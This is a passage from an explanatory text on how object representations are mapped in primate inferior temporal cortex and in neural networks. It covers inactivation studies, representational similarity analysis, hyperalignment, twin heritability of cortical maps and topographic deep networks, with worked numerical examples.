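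The deficit averaged only about 2 percentage points of accuracy, but it was concentrated in particular pairings. Rajalingham and DiCarlo used half the trials to find the most and least affected pairings at each site and the other half to measure the deficits, so that chance extremes would not inflate the difference. The most affected pairing lost 0.44 on a behavioural version of $d'$, and the least affected lost 0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero. They estimate that a typical site contributes to about a quarter of the pairings.

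Nearby sites had similar patterns of deficit. For sites less than a millimetre apart, the noise-corrected correlation between patterns was 0.92, and it fell with distance. But much of the similarity at short range comes from silencing the same cells twice. The drug spread over 2.5 millimetres, and two spheres of that diameter with centres a millimetre apart share 43 per cent of their volume. Closer ones share more. Rajalingham and DiCarlo therefore take the 0.92 as a sign that the deficits are repeatable. To account for the decline with distance, they averaged earlier recordings from IT over the same 2.5 millimetres. After this averaging, the similarity of neighbouring neurons gave roughly the decline they had measured.

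In recordings made near 11 of the sites before the injections, how well the local neurons discriminated between two objects significantly predicted the deficits, but how strongly they responded did not. Recordings from the most distant site did not predict the deficits either. To see how discrimination differs from response strength, suppose the neurons at a site average 20 pulses a second for the dog, 20 for the bear, 10 for the chair and 5 for the plane, with the same variability for each. Based on response strength, silencing the site should hurt the choice between dog and bear. But its activity is the same for both animals, so it can't help to tell them apart, while it does carry some information about chair versus plane.

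So position predicts what a piece of IT contributes, at least over a few millimetres, most likely because it predicts tuning. Rajalingham and DiCarlo had hypothesised that a neuron carrying useful information contributes to the task wherever in IT it lies, and their results fit that. This method needs no map in an ordinary network, because researchers can silence any set of units, adjacent or not, and compare the deficits with what those units discriminate. An early simulation by Rajalingham, Lee and DiCarlo (2018), in *Selective behavioral deficits from focal inactivation of primate inferior temporal (IT) cortex*, reproduced the monkeys' deficits only slightly better with a trained layout than with a random one, though researchers have since used a network model to choose stimulation sites.

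One older result is harder to reconcile with these findings. When surgeons removed nearly all of the front part of IT from both sides of monkeys' brains, the animals' ability to categorize objects fell by only 10 to 15 per cent. Rajalingham and DiCarlo suggest that other visual areas can take over after permanent damage, and that some tasks may be too easy to reveal a loss.

### Categories or dimensions

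Researchers agree that the patches exist but disagree about what the map as a whole represents. On one view, IT contains separate modules for a few important categories, each with its own specialized machinery. Researchers have found regions in people for faces, bodies, scenes and strings of letters, but not for cars or shoes. Supporters also point to long-range connections that differ between regions, and to similar activity in people born blind.

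The alternative is that IT maps one continuous space of visual features across its surface, and the patches are just where faces or bodies fall on that map. This would explain why face regions lie inside a much larger area that prefers animals, while scene regions lie in an area that prefers inanimate things. *A large-scale fMRI dataset for the visual processing of naturalistic scenes* found this division in each of thirty people, and a groove in the fusiform gyrus separated the two areas.

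In *A map of object space in primate inferotemporal cortex*, Bao, She and colleagues (2020) made the continuous view specific enough to test. They stimulated a part of macaque IT with no known preference, used fMRI to see where the activity spread, and found a network of three connected patches. To find out what the cells there preferred, they needed to describe any object with a few numbers, so they showed AlexNet 1,224 pictures (51 objects from 24 angles each) and applied principal component analysis to the activations of a late layer. This method finds the direction along which the activity patterns vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on.

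The first component ran roughly from spiky objects to stubby ones, and the second from animate to inanimate. Together they divide objects into four groups. Faces are stubby and animate, bodies are spiky and animate, and the newly found network responded most to spiky, inanimate objects. Nobody knew of a region for the fourth group, stubby inanimate objects such as radios and cups. Bao and colleagues showed monkeys pictures of such objects and found a set of regions that responded to them, as Medical Xpress (2020) reports.

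This is good evidence because the prediction came before the discovery and would not have come from a list of known categories. Bao told Caltech Magazine's *Object Lesson* that, to Bao's knowledge, no deep network had correctly predicted an unknown feature of the brain before. The prediction needed only AlexNet's representational geometry, not a map of its units. In another test, a picture's place in the space described the body patch's responses better than whether the picture showed a body did.

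The names of the axes are less well supported. When Bao and colleagues repeated the analysis with 1,593 other pictures, the second component separated curved shapes from straight-edged ones and no longer ran clearly from animate to inanimate. Earlier, Baldassi and colleagues (2013), in *Shape Similarity, Better than Semantic Membership, Accounts for the Structure*, had grouped objects by the activity they evoked in IT and found that most groups mixed animate and inanimate things. A linear decoder could still separate the two better than chance, so a decoder can extract a distinction that doesn't stand out in the geometry.

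The number of axes is also in dispute. The first 50 components captured 85 per cent of the variation in AlexNet's layer, yet Bao and colleagues found no anatomical clustering by any component after the first two. This may be partly because they recorded from patches that differ on those two. *High-dimensional topographic organization of visual features in the primate temporal lobe* (2023) instead mapped preferences along 25 dimensions. It found the same four networks in two monkeys, but it also found separate stripes of cortex preferring animate things, a pattern the four networks could not explain.

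Parts of IT are also organized by position in the visual field, and *Retinotopic Organization of Scene Areas in Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex* notes that these retinotopic maps partly overlap the face patches. It is uncertain whether Bao's map extends to people, according to *The spatial and temporal structure of visual object space* (researchportal.be). *Mapping object space dimensions* (2025) lists shape, size, animacy, humanness, agency and meaning among the proposed candidates for organizing the space. However, *A compressed hierarchy for visual form processing in the tree shrew* (2025) found cells in the tree shrew's visual pathway tuned to different sectors of Bao's space, including faces.

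### Laying a sheet through a network's geometry

If IT is a continuous space spread over a surface, then spreading a suitable space over a surface should produce something like IT. Doshi and Konkle tried this with AlexNet, using Teuvo Kohonen's self-organizing map algorithm. Each unit of the map has a fixed place on a flat grid and a tuning vector, which is a movable point in the network's activation space.

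1. Pass 50,000 photographs through the trained network and keep the 4,096 activations of its second-to-last layer for each. The network itself does not change.
2. Make a grid of 20 by 20 units and spread their tuning vectors evenly over the plane of the first two principal components.
3. For a photograph with activations $x$, find the unit whose tuning vector $w$ is closest to $x$ in Euclidean distance. This unit is the winner.
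4. Move every unit's tuning vector towards $x$, with the winner moving furthest and its neighbours on the grid moving nearly as far:

$$w\leftarrow w+L\,\eta\,(x-w),\qquad \eta=e^{-D^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

5. Go through all the photographs 100 times, reducing both the step size $L$ and the neighbourhood radius $\sigma$ after each pass.

$D$ is the distance from the winner on the grid, not in activation space. Suppose the input is the cat from the two-unit example, at (4, 6), and the winner's tuning vector is at (2, 2). With $L$ at its starting value of 0.3, the winner's vector moves 30 per cent of the way towards the cat, to (2.6, 3.2). If a neighbour has its tuning vector at (1, 2) and $\eta=0.5$, its vector moves 15 per cent of the way, to (1.45, 2.6).

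The radius starts at 10 squares, so a unit 10 squares from the winner still moves 61 per cent as much as the winner, and large areas of the map take shape together. Once the radius shrinks to one square, a unit two squares away moves 14 per cent as much and a unit 10 squares away hardly moves. The later passes therefore adjust details without changing the overall arrangement.

Doshi and Konkle computed the finished map's response to a new picture by taking the dot product of each unit's tuning vector with the picture's activations. They then ran the tests neuroscientists use on people. One large area of the map responded more strongly to animals and another to inanimate objects, and there was a similar division between things that are big and small in real life. The map also had a cluster of face-selective units, mostly within the animal area, and a cluster of scene-selective units, mostly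 within the inanimate area.

The algorithm produces a smooth map from any input, so smoothness alone is not evidence of learned structure. Maps built from an untrained AlexNet or from raw pixels did not have these large areas, so the divisions depend on features that the network learned. The divisions also appeared, less clearly, when the network was trained without category labels.

The map of animal preferences does not require recognizable objects, either. Doshi and Konkle scrambled pictures so that people could no longer name the objects, but kept the local texture and rough form. The map for these pictures correlated at 0.93 with the map for the originals. Human cortex also keeps its layout for such pictures, so "animate" may be a convenient name for a collection of textures and curves.

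The map differed from the brain in other respects. Human cortex has three broad zones, for big objects, small objects and animals of any size. The map had four because it separated big animals from small ones. It also had a cluster for cars, which no one has found in people, and no distinct cluster for bodies. These differences are evidence against AlexNet's feature space as a description of human vision, but they don't undermine the main argument that face and scene regions can arise without machinery reserved for faces or scenes. The map doesn't show that these regions arise that way in the brain, and Doshi and Konkle do not offer the algorithm as a model of how cortex develops.

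The map also consists of 400 units added after AlexNet was trained, not AlexNet's own units. Nothing in the network receives their output, so removing the face cluster would not affect AlexNet's ability to classify images.

### What a plane leaves out

The activity of 4,096 units can vary in thousands of independent directions, but a plane has only two, so flattening has to distort some distances. Suppose faces, bodies, tools and buildings each activate a different unit, giving the patterns (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on. Every pair is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, apart. At most three points on a plane can all be the same distance from one another. The most even arrangement of four is a square, and if its sides are 1.41, its diagonals are 2. The two pairs on the diagonals will look less alike than the other four pairs, although all the activity patterns are equally different.

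Plotting only the first two principal components causes another problem, because patterns that differ only in the remaining directions land on the same spot. A self-organizing map avoids some of this by bending its sheet to pass close to as many pictures as it can. Neighbouring units on the grid then have similar tuning, but similar pictures can end up with units that are far apart. The same thing happens if we run a string through nine points in a square, numbered in the order the string reaches them:

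| 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 7 | 8 | 9 |

Consecutive numbers on the string are always next to each other in the square, but so are 1 and 6, which are five steps apart on the string. V1 has a similar problem because the two dimensions of its surface already represent position in the visual field. It fits in orientation and eye preference by repeating them many times across the surface.

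Doshi and Konkle checked their fit by measuring the average distance between a picture and its winning unit, which fell during training. This distance measures how close the sheet of units is to the pictures, but it would not reveal folds in the sheet. With 50,000 pictures and 400 units, each unit also represents 125 pictures on average, so the map cannot show differences among pictures that share a unit.

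The same caution applies to the two-dimensional plots that interpretability researchers make of network activations. Some use principal components, and others use methods such as t-SNE and UMAP, which preserve each point's nearest neighbours better than longer distances. Flattening the data may create a gap between two clusters or make two groups seem to touch. Researchers can check by measuring the distances in the full space, and by repeating the plot with different inputs, since a new set of pictures was enough to change the meaning of Bao's second axis. Doshi and Konkle checked the four zones that didn't match the brain by plotting the RDM of AlexNet's layer with a different method. The four groups were still there, which makes it unlikely that the self-organizing map had created them.

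The cortex has a physical surface, so an electrode in one group of neurons will miss a similar group on a separate part of it. In a plot of a network's activations, two points that are close together may represent quite different activity patterns, so researchers who want to change one pattern have to identify it from the full set of activations.

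## The same geometry on different maps in different people

Two monkeys may both have a face patch in roughly the same place, but researchers can't match the neurons in one patch one-to-one with those in the other, if only because the numbers differ. Comparing a monkey with a person is harder still, since researchers usually record from single cells in monkeys and scan people. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) describes the same difficulty with network models, whose units have no obvious counterparts among the recorded neurons or voxels. RSA avoids the problem because every distance it uses is between two activity patterns in the same brain or network.

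### Ninety-two pictures in two species

Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues (2008), in *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey*, compared IT responses in monkeys and people to the same 92 pictures of faces, bodies and other objects. The monkey data came from 674 neurons in two animals, recorded one at a time while each picture appeared for 105 milliseconds. A neuron's response was its average firing rate in a 140-millisecond window. Four people saw the pictures in a scanner, and the researchers used the 316 IT voxels, each about 2 millimetres across, that had responded most strongly to objects in separate data.

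Each species' RDM has 4,186 distances, one for each pair of the 92 pictures. The two sets of distances correlated at 0.49. When Kriegeskorte and colleagues shuffled the picture labels 10,000 times, no shuffle gave a correlation that high. In both species, animate and inanimate things formed separate clusters, and faces and bodies formed separate groups within the animate cluster. The human clusters remained when the researchers left out the best-known face and place areas.

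The RDMs would correlate even if human and monkey IT shared only a few broad categories, so Kriegeskorte and colleagues also looked within categories. The correlation was 0.51 among animate things, 0.20 among inanimate ones and −0.05 among the 12 human faces. Twelve faces make only 66 pairs, so a real match could have gone undetected, but human faces were also further apart in human IT than in monkey IT. Each species may have a special way of representing its own faces.

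A correlation of 0.49 is hard to judge by itself. In the same four people, the RDMs of IT and early visual cortex correlated at 0.38, although the animate and inanimate clusters were strong in IT and almost absent in early visual cortex. Shared noise may have raised that figure, because both regions' data came from the same scans. Two regions can have substantially correlated RDMs and still emphasize different things, so the matching clusters in monkey and human IT are better evidence that the two are alike than the correlation is.

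The geometry of IT is also related to behaviour. Mur, Meys and colleagues found that people tend to judge two objects similar when the objects evoke similar patterns in human IT, and that IT explained these judgements better than early visual cortex did (*Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation*, 2013). This makes it more plausible that the brain uses the distances between patterns, but the study didn't test whether changing those distances would change the judgements.

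### Measuring distances through noise

An RDM depends on the choice of distance. Kriegeskorte and colleagues used correlation distance, which is 1 minus the correlation between two patterns. By Euclidean distance, the pattern (1, 2, 3) is closer to (3, 2, 1) than to (2, 4, 6), at 2.8 versus 3.7. Correlation distance reverses the order, at 2 versus 0, because correlation ignores the overall strength of a response and (2, 4, 6) is (1, 2, 3) doubled.

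Correlation distance is also an exception to the rule that rotation leaves an RDM unchanged. Correlation subtracts each pattern's average across units, and a rotation can change that average. Reordering the units still leaves the RDM unchanged. A third option, Mahalanobis distance, is Euclidean distance after a rescaling that makes the noise equal in every direction. If the noise in different voxels is independent, a voxel with four times the noise of another counts a quarter as much.

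A worse problem is that noise makes distances too large. Two identical patterns will look slightly different in every measurement, and since a distance can't be negative, these errors never cancel out. The usual remedy is cross-validation, in which the experimenter measures the difference between two patterns in separate scanning runs and multiplies the results together instead of squaring their average.

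Suppose the true difference in one voxel's response to two pictures is 3, and each run measures it as 2 or 4 with equal chance. The true squared distance is 9.

| Run 1 | Run 2 | Average, squared | Run 1 × run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| **Mean** | | **9.5** | **9** |

On average, the ordinary estimate is too high by 0.5, while the cross-validated one is right. If the true difference is 0, the products are 1, −1, −1 and 1, which average 0. A cross-validated distance can therefore be negative, which allows the estimates to centre on zero when there is no true difference.

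Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*, give the general result. With $M$ runs, the ordinary estimate of a squared distance $d$ has the expected value

$$E(\hat d)=d+\frac{\text{variance of the noise in one run}}{M}.$$

Cross-validation removes the second term but makes the estimates more variable. When the true distance is zero and the noise is normally distributed, their variance with $M$ runs is $M/(M-1)$ times as large. Cross-validation therefore doubles the variance with two runs but adds only 11 per cent with ten.

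A bias that is the same for every pair does little harm, because the correlation between two RDMs is unaffected by a constant added to all the distances. The bias becomes a problem when some pairs are noisier than others. Diedrichsen and colleagues simulated data that were pure noise, with slightly correlated errors for conditions measured one after another, and tested which of two models fitted better. With ordinary distances, the same model fitted better about 77 per cent of the time. With cross-validated distances, each model fitted better half the time, as it should when there is no signal.

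The 2008 comparison did not use cross-validated distances. But the monkey and human data came from separate experiments, each with the pictures in random order, so noise is unlikely to have created the match and more likely to have weakened it.

Noise also limits how well any model can do. Even a model with exactly the right geometry won't correlate perfectly with an RDM from a noisy brain scan. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe how to estimate the best achievable score, called the noise ceiling:

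1. Average the RDMs of all the participants and correlate that average with each participant's own RDM. The mean of these correlations is the upper bound. It is too generous, because each person's noise is also in the average.
2. Do the same again, but leave each person out of the average before comparing it with that person's RDM. This gives the lower bound.

If the ceiling's bounds are 0.30 and 0.36, a model that scores 0.33 fits as well as the data can show, and a model that scores 0.15 has missed some of the structure in the data. Researchers who rank networks by their similarity to the brain rely on ceilings like this. However, the calculation treats every difference between people as noise. Real differences in geometry between people would therefore lower the ceiling, just as a worse scanner would.

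### Similar distances on dissimilar maps

When a region's map differs between two people, neuroscientists often assume that the region computes something different in each. Alternatively, people may arrive at much the same representation and lay it out differently. Bogdan Petre, Martin Lindquist and Tor Wager tested the assumption directly.

*Common representations underlie idiosyncratic neural topographies* (2025) used fMRI data from 207 pairs of unrelated people in the Human Connectome Project, a large collection of brain scans. The study divided the brain into 518 regions and used each person's responses to 23 conditions from tasks that included moving parts of the body, gambling and holding things in memory. It computed two scores for each pair of people in each region.

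The first score measures how alike two people's maps are. It is the cosine similarity between their activity patterns for the same condition, averaged over conditions. Cosine similarity is 1 if two patterns point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The second score measures how alike their geometries are. Petre and colleagues computed cross-validated Mahalanobis distances between the 23 conditions, 253 per person, and compared the two people's RDMs. They used a version of cosine similarity from Diedrichsen and colleagues that accounts for correlated errors between distances involving the same condition.

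The two scores can differ even with two voxels. Suppose one person's voxels respond like the two units in the earlier example, with (4, 6) for the cat, (1, 6) for the dog and (1, 2) for the truck. In a second person the voxels are swapped, giving (6, 4), (6, 1) and (2, 1). The cosine similarities between the two people's patterns are 0.92 for the cat, 0.32 for the dog and 0.80 for the truck, so the map score, their mean, is 0.68. The distances between the cat, dog and truck patterns are the same in both people, so the geometry score is 1.

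In the real data, maps differed most between people in areas that combine information from several senses and lie many processing steps from the eyes, ears and muscles, but the geometries in those areas were more alike than elsewhere. Petre and colleagues found a similar pattern in an hour of scans from each person at rest, using 25 networks of co-active regions in place of the tasks.

*Representations converge as brain maps diverge along the cortical hierarchy*, their 2026 preprint, reports the result for 414 people. Differences between people's maps were associated with differences in their geometry only in regions under strong architectural constraint, such as sensory-motor cortex, where many axons have a thick coating of myelin, a fatty insulation. In higher areas, differences between people's maps were a poor predictor of differences in their geometry.

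It's less certain that geometry becomes more alike in higher areas. In *Deeper brain circuits are more self-organized* (2025), a conference abstract on data from the same project, Petre and colleagues wrote that the similarity of maps fell steeply towards higher areas, while the similarity of geometry had no such relationship with the hierarchy. It's safer to conclude that geometry stays similar between people in higher areas even though their maps differ.

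The 23 conditions are also very different from one another. Almost every brain will distinguish moving a foot from placing a bet, so people could share a geometry across these conditions and still differ in finer distinctions, as with the human faces in the comparison between species. Han and Bonner (2025), in *High-dimensional structure underlying individual differences in naturalistic visual experience*, scanned people watching films and found patterns unique to each person across many dimensions of visual cortex activity. Visconti di Oleggio Castello and colleagues (2025), in *Individual differences shape conceptual representation in the brain*, found individual differences in maps of concepts that reflected people's cognitive traits. If that holds up, some differences between maps in higher areas are not just different layouts of the same representation.

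Sensory maps also vary from person to person. *Variability of visual field maps in human early extrastriate cortex* reports that in the left hemisphere of most people, the maps in V2 and V3, the areas next to V1, differ from the textbook arrangement.

### What the twins add

Petre and colleagues also asked whether maps and geometries are inherited. The Human Connectome Project includes identical twins, who share essentially all their genes, and fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twin share their upbringing to the same degree, a trait that runs closer in identical twins is probably partly genetic. In the simplest version of the calculation, heritability is

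$$h^2=2\,(r_{\text{identical}}-r_{\text{fraternal}}),$$

where each $r$ is the correlation between twins. The model that Petre and colleagues used divides the variation into a part due to genes, a part due to the environment that siblings share, and a remainder that includes measurement error.

In their 2025 abstract, Petre and colleagues estimate heritability at 0.04 for maps (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.06) and 0.01 for geometry (−0.02 to 0.05). They call the maps "highly heritable" and conclude that geometry is probably learned.

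Those words are too strong for the numbers. By the simple formula, a heritability of 0.04 means that the correlation is just 0.02 higher for identical twins than for fraternal twins. The intervals also overlap, from 0.02 to 0.05. The estimate for maps is distinguishable from zero and the estimate for geometry isn't, but showing that the two differ from each other would require testing the difference itself. Noise could also explain some of the gap, since measurement error counts as non-genetic variation and makes the less reliable measure look less heritable.

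The influence of genes on some maps is much better established. *Heritable functional architecture in human visual cortex* (Alvarez, Finlayson and colleagues, 2021) reports that maps of the visual field in V1, V2 and V3 were more alike in identical twins than in fraternal twins.

The versions of the work by Petre and colleagues differ on the role of upbringing. According to the 2025 abstract, the early environment that siblings share "played no role", which the other conference abstract calls surprising. The 2026 preprint, with 394 twins, describes geometry as sensitive to the developmental environment. A differently worded abstract of the preprint, *Cortical maps diverge, representations converge along cortical hierarchy*, says only that maps are more heritable than geometry. The twin results therefore weakly support the idea that people learn their geometry, but the comparison of unrelated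 people doesn't depend on them.

### Rotating one brain onto another

If two people have the same geometry on different maps, a rotation should turn one person's activity patterns into the other's. James Haxby and colleagues developed a method called hyperalignment to find it. People watch the same film in a scanner, so that each moment of the film gives one pattern per person. With the patterns as the rows of a table $B$ for one person, and the group's average patterns as the rows of $M$, the method looks for the rotation $R$ that makes

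$$\|BR-M\|$$

as small as possible. It allows reflections too. After rotating everyone, it recomputes the average and repeats.

The rotated table from the two-unit example can serve as a second person's responses, with (7.2, 0.4) for the cat, (5.4, 2.8) for the dog and (2.2, 0.4) for the truck. Rotating these patterns back by 53 degrees lines up all three with the first person's. Suppose a picture of a bird evokes (5.2, 1.4) in the second person. The same rotation gives a predicted response of (2, 5) for the first person, who has never seen the picture, and an experimenter can check this by showing it to them.

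The rotation must be tested on data that weren't used to fit it. It can't make unequal distances equal, but in a region with 316 voxels it has 49,770 adjustable numbers, enough to fit a good deal of noise. Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues (2020) therefore report tests in *Hyperalignment* on parts of a film that the fitting did not use. They tried to identify which short segment a person was watching from other people's patterns, where guessing would succeed less than 0.1 per cent of the time. Average accuracy across small patches of cortex was 1.0 per cent when brains were matched by anatomy and 13.7 per cent with hyperalignment.

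The correlation between people's geometries also rose, from 0.21 to 0.32. A single rotation would preserve distances and leave this correlation unchanged, but the method works on small overlapping patches and combines the results, so a patch in one brain can take in signals from just outside the matching patch in another. RSA removes the need to match neurons, but researchers still have to choose which regions to compare, and anatomical borders can place the same information in different regions in different people. Petre and colleagues used fixed regions, so they may have underestimated how similar the geometries are.

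Hyperalignment can also recover a person's map. Haxby and colleagues describe predicting where face-selective cortex lies in someone's brain by rotating other people's face maps into that person's voxels. The predictions correlated above 0.80 with the person's own map in several visual areas. An RDM alone cannot produce these predictions, because they also require the rotation, which comes from data on that person's brain.

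A rotation works better than a simple adjustment of the map in some areas but not in others. In *Representational geometry, not topography, best characterizes human neural activity* (2024), Petre and colleagues compared hyperalignment with a warp, which stretches and shifts one person's map to fit another's but keeps neighbours together. They fitted both methods to the same resting scans from 139 pairs of people and tested how well each predicted responses to tasks. The warp predicted better in visual cortex and the touch and movement areas, and hyperalignment predicted better in higher areas.

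This is stronger evidence than the heritability figures, because both methods had the same training data and had to predict something new. It also shows that a map is useful in visual cortex, where the assumption that neighbours stay neighbours is nearly true, so a method that uses it needs fewer parameters. In higher areas, the same assumption hinders prediction.

An ordinary network has no neighbouring units that must stay together, so warping doesn't apply to it, but rotation does. Two networks with the same design and training data but different random starting weights are much like two people in this respect. Petre and colleagues cite 2019 work by Kornblith and colleagues in which such networks reached similar geometries with different weights. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure for these comparisons, is closely related to RSA. Diedrichsen and colleagues show that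 CKA equals their similarity score for RDMs when that score uses ordinary distances instead of cross-validated ones.

Comparing some parts of a network requires a stricter match than a rotation. Ignoring rotations makes sense for a transformer's residual stream, which can rotate freely. Feed-forward units can't, so allowing rotations could make two layers look equivalent even when none of their units have the same tuning. It is more informative there to look for a reordering that pairs the units up. Researchers can also feed one network's realigned activations into the later layers of the other and check whether the output is still right, which they can't do with people. Similar distances alone wouldn't guarantee the right output, just as two networks that compute the same function can have different geometries.

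### What a voxel averages away

All the human results above come from fMRI, where a voxel's signal is roughly an average over many nearby neurons. Suppose one neuron fires at 4 for a picture of a cat and 0 for a picture of a truck, and another does the opposite. If they sit in different voxels, the two pictures produce the patterns (4, 0) and (0, 4), which are 5.7 apart. If the same neurons, with the same tuning, share a voxel, its average is 2 for both pictures and the distance is 0.

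The geometry that a scanner measures depends on where the neurons lie, even though the geometry of the population itself does not. In a monkey's V1, preferred orientation shifts so quickly that a line across a 2-millimetre voxel would pass through the full range of orientations about four times, so most of the information about orientation would cancel out. *Neuronal tuning and population representations of shape and category*, a study that recorded from single cells in human visual cortex, makes the general point that fMRI doesn't support strong inferences about neuronal tuning without further assumptions.

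In the study by Petre and colleagues, two people could therefore have the same geometry at the scale of voxels and different geometries at the scale of neurons, or the reverse. Averaging could also contribute to the link between maps and geometry in sensory-motor cortex, because changing the layout there changes which neurons each voxel averages together. The comparison between monkeys and people gives some reassurance about the broad structure, since the same clusters appeared in single neurons and in voxels. It gives less reassurance about the human faces, where averaging might have hidden a match.

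In *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023) suggest one remedy, which is to build voxel averaging into the model and treat its range as an adjustable number when comparing the model with fMRI data. This is partly possible with a convolutional network, because each grid of activations follows the layout of the picture. A fully connected layer has no local neighbourhood to average over unless someone first assigns positions to its units.

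## A vision network trained to form cortical maps

The Topographic Deep Artificial Neural Network (TDANN) is an image network whose units have positions on a sheet, and its training favours similar responses in neighbouring units. In *A Unifying Framework for Functional Organization* (2024), Margalit, Lee and colleagues compared its maps with those of macaque V1 and the human ventral temporal cortex (VTC). The units that process the picture make up the TDANN's map, so stimulating or removing a patch of the map can change the network's output. Doshi and Konkle instead added a separate map to AlexNet.

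Topographic networks from a few years earlier modeled the higher visual areas. *Topographic Deep Artificial Neural Networks (TDANNs) predict face selectivity topography* (2019) described a first version of the TDANN, which produced areas that responded more to faces than to objects, as in monkey IT. Keller, Gao and Welling (2021), in *Modeling Category-Selective Cortical Regions with Topographic Variational Autoencoders*, produced category-selective areas by making units within a small window of a 64 by 64 grid share their variance. In 2022 Blauch, Behrmann and Plaut published the Interactive Topographic Network, which penalizes long connections. Margalit and colleagues wanted one training method that would produce realistic maps in both an early layer and a late one.

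### Placing the units

The TDANN starts from ResNet-18, a widely used convolutional network. Every convolutional layer except the first has its own square sheet, about as large as the human brain area it models. The fourth layer models V1 and has 100,352 units on 13.5 square centimetres. The ninth models VTC and has 25,088 units on 49 square centimetres. Units that respond to nearby parts of the image sit near each other, so each sheet has a retinotopic map before training begins.

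The finer arrangement is harder to produce because changing the weights of one shared detector changes units across the whole sheet. If the units' positions were arbitrary, a change that smoothed the map in one place would probably make it less smooth in another. Margalit and colleagues therefore prepared the positions in advance.

1. Train an ordinary ResNet-18 and place its units retinotopically.
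2. Pick a small neighbourhood at random, swap two of its units, and undo the swap if it makes neighbours' responses to striped patterns less alike. Try 500 swaps, then pick another neighbourhood, 10,000 times in all.
3. Fix the positions permanently and reset every weight to a random value.
4. Train the network again, this time with a reward for smooth maps.

Some of the order in the finished maps could come from the second step. Lu and colleagues avoided this problem with All-TNN, a network in which each unit has its own weights and training rewards neighbouring units for having similar weights. It developed smooth orientation maps in its first layer and category clusters in its last. The same network trained without the smoothness reward developed neither, so training on natural pictures isn't enough to produce these maps. Adding the reward can produce them without shared detectors.

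### The spatial loss

A loss is a number that training tries to make small. The TDANN's has two parts. The task loss comes from a method called SimCLR, which makes two altered views of the same picture, such as different crops, and trains the network to give them similar activity patterns while keeping the patterns for different pictures apart. This is self-supervised learning, meaning that it needs no category labels. The other part is the spatial loss, $SL$, which Margalit and colleagues computed for each layer $k$ and added with a weight $\alpha$ of 0.25:

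$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\alpha\sum_k SL_k,\qquad SL=1-\operatorname{corr}\!\left(r,\frac{1}{d+1}\right).$$

For each pair of units in a neighbourhood, $r$ is the correlation between their responses across a batch of pictures, and $d$ is the distance between them on the sheet. The second correlation, corr, is computed across these pairs and is high when nearby units respond alike and distant units don't.

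For example, suppose three units, A, B and C, lie in a row, with B 1 millimetre from A and C 3 millimetres beyond B. The last two columns show what happens if B and C swap positions.

| Pair | $r$ | $d$ | $1/(d+1)$ | $d$ after swap | $1/(d+1)$ after swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.8 | 1 | 0.50 | 4 | 0.20 |
| B and C | 0.3 | 3 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.25 |
| A and C | 0.1 | 4 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.50 |

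In the original order, the correlation between the $r$ column and the inverse distances is 0.99, so the spatial loss is 0.01. The swap doesn't change what the network computes, but the correlation falls to −0.82 and the loss rises to 1.82. Since the positions of the TDANN's units are fixed, training can lower the spatial loss only by changing the weights, and with them the units' tuning.

An older version of the loss required $r$ to equal the inverse distance. Two units 0.05 millimetres apart on the sheet have an inverse distance of 0.95, so they would have to respond almost identically. The newer loss only requires $r$ to rise and fall with the inverse distance, so halving all three correlations in the table leaves the loss at 0.01. When Margalit and colleagues trained networks with the older loss at the same weight, category-selective patches almost never formed.

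### How close the maps come

Margalit and colleagues tested the V1-like layer as a physiologist would, by showing the network striped patterns at eight orientations and mapping each unit's preferred orientation. The ranges below cover five networks trained from different random initial weights.

| | TDANN | Same network, no spatial loss | Macaque V1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness of the orientation map | 0.64 to 0.83 | 0.28 to 0.39 | 0.68 |
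| Pinwheel density | 2.0 to 2.3 | 0.2 to 0.8 | about 3.1 |
| Sharply tuned units or neurons | 20 to 31% | 35 to 50% | 45% |

The smoothness score compares the tuning of the closest pairs of units with that of the least similar pairs. A higher score isn't necessarily better. Two self-organizing maps that Margalit and colleagues built for comparison scored between 0.81 and 0.92, smoother than the monkey's map.

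Pinwheel density is given per square millimetre for the macaque, but for the network it is given per square whose side is the spacing between columns that prefer the same orientation. That spacing is about 1 millimetre in macaques, so the two figures are roughly comparable, but it is about 3.5 millimetres in the TDANN. Per square millimetre of sheet, the network has less than a tenth as many pinwheels as the monkey. Margalit and colleagues attribute this partly to modelling the larger human V1, and found that adding units would reduce the spacing.

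The spatial loss made the map more like a monkey's, but the last row of the table shows that it also made the individual units less like a monkey's neurons, because fewer of them were sharply tuned.

Margalit and colleagues tested the VTC-like layer with a functional localizer of 1,440 pictures of faces, bodies, written characters, places and objects, and compared the network with eight people who had seen the same pictures in a scanner. The TDANN had patches selective for each category, and their number and area did not differ significantly from those in people. This agreement is loose because the number of patches depends on the selectivity cut-off for units or voxels, which was 4 for people and 2 for the TDANN on the same statistical scale.

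The arrangement of the patches was partly wrong. Unlike human VTC, the network had a large place-selective patch in the middle of the sheet with face patches on either side, and it also had patches for objects. Margalit and colleagues scored how often units selective for two categories occur in the same small areas, where 0.5 means no relationship. Faces and bodies scored about the same in the network (0.63 to 0.71) as in people (0.66 to 0.72). Faces and places scored much lower in the network (0.14 to 0.26) than in people (0.40 to 0.45), meaning they were more separated in the network.

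Margalit and colleagues used these comparisons to choose the weight of the spatial loss, so they are not a fully independent test. Maps did not form without the spatial loss, and they deteriorated when its weight was too high. Still, a single weight had to produce both pinwheels and face patches, and the values that suited the different measures all fell between 0.1 and 0.25.

The reward for smoothness was not enough on its own either. When the researchers replaced SimCLR with ordinary training on category labels and kept the same spatial loss, the V1-like layer still had pinwheels, but the VTC-like layer had no category patches. Training on noise or simple artificial patterns also produced only V1-like maps. The high-level map depends on what the network has learned about natural images.

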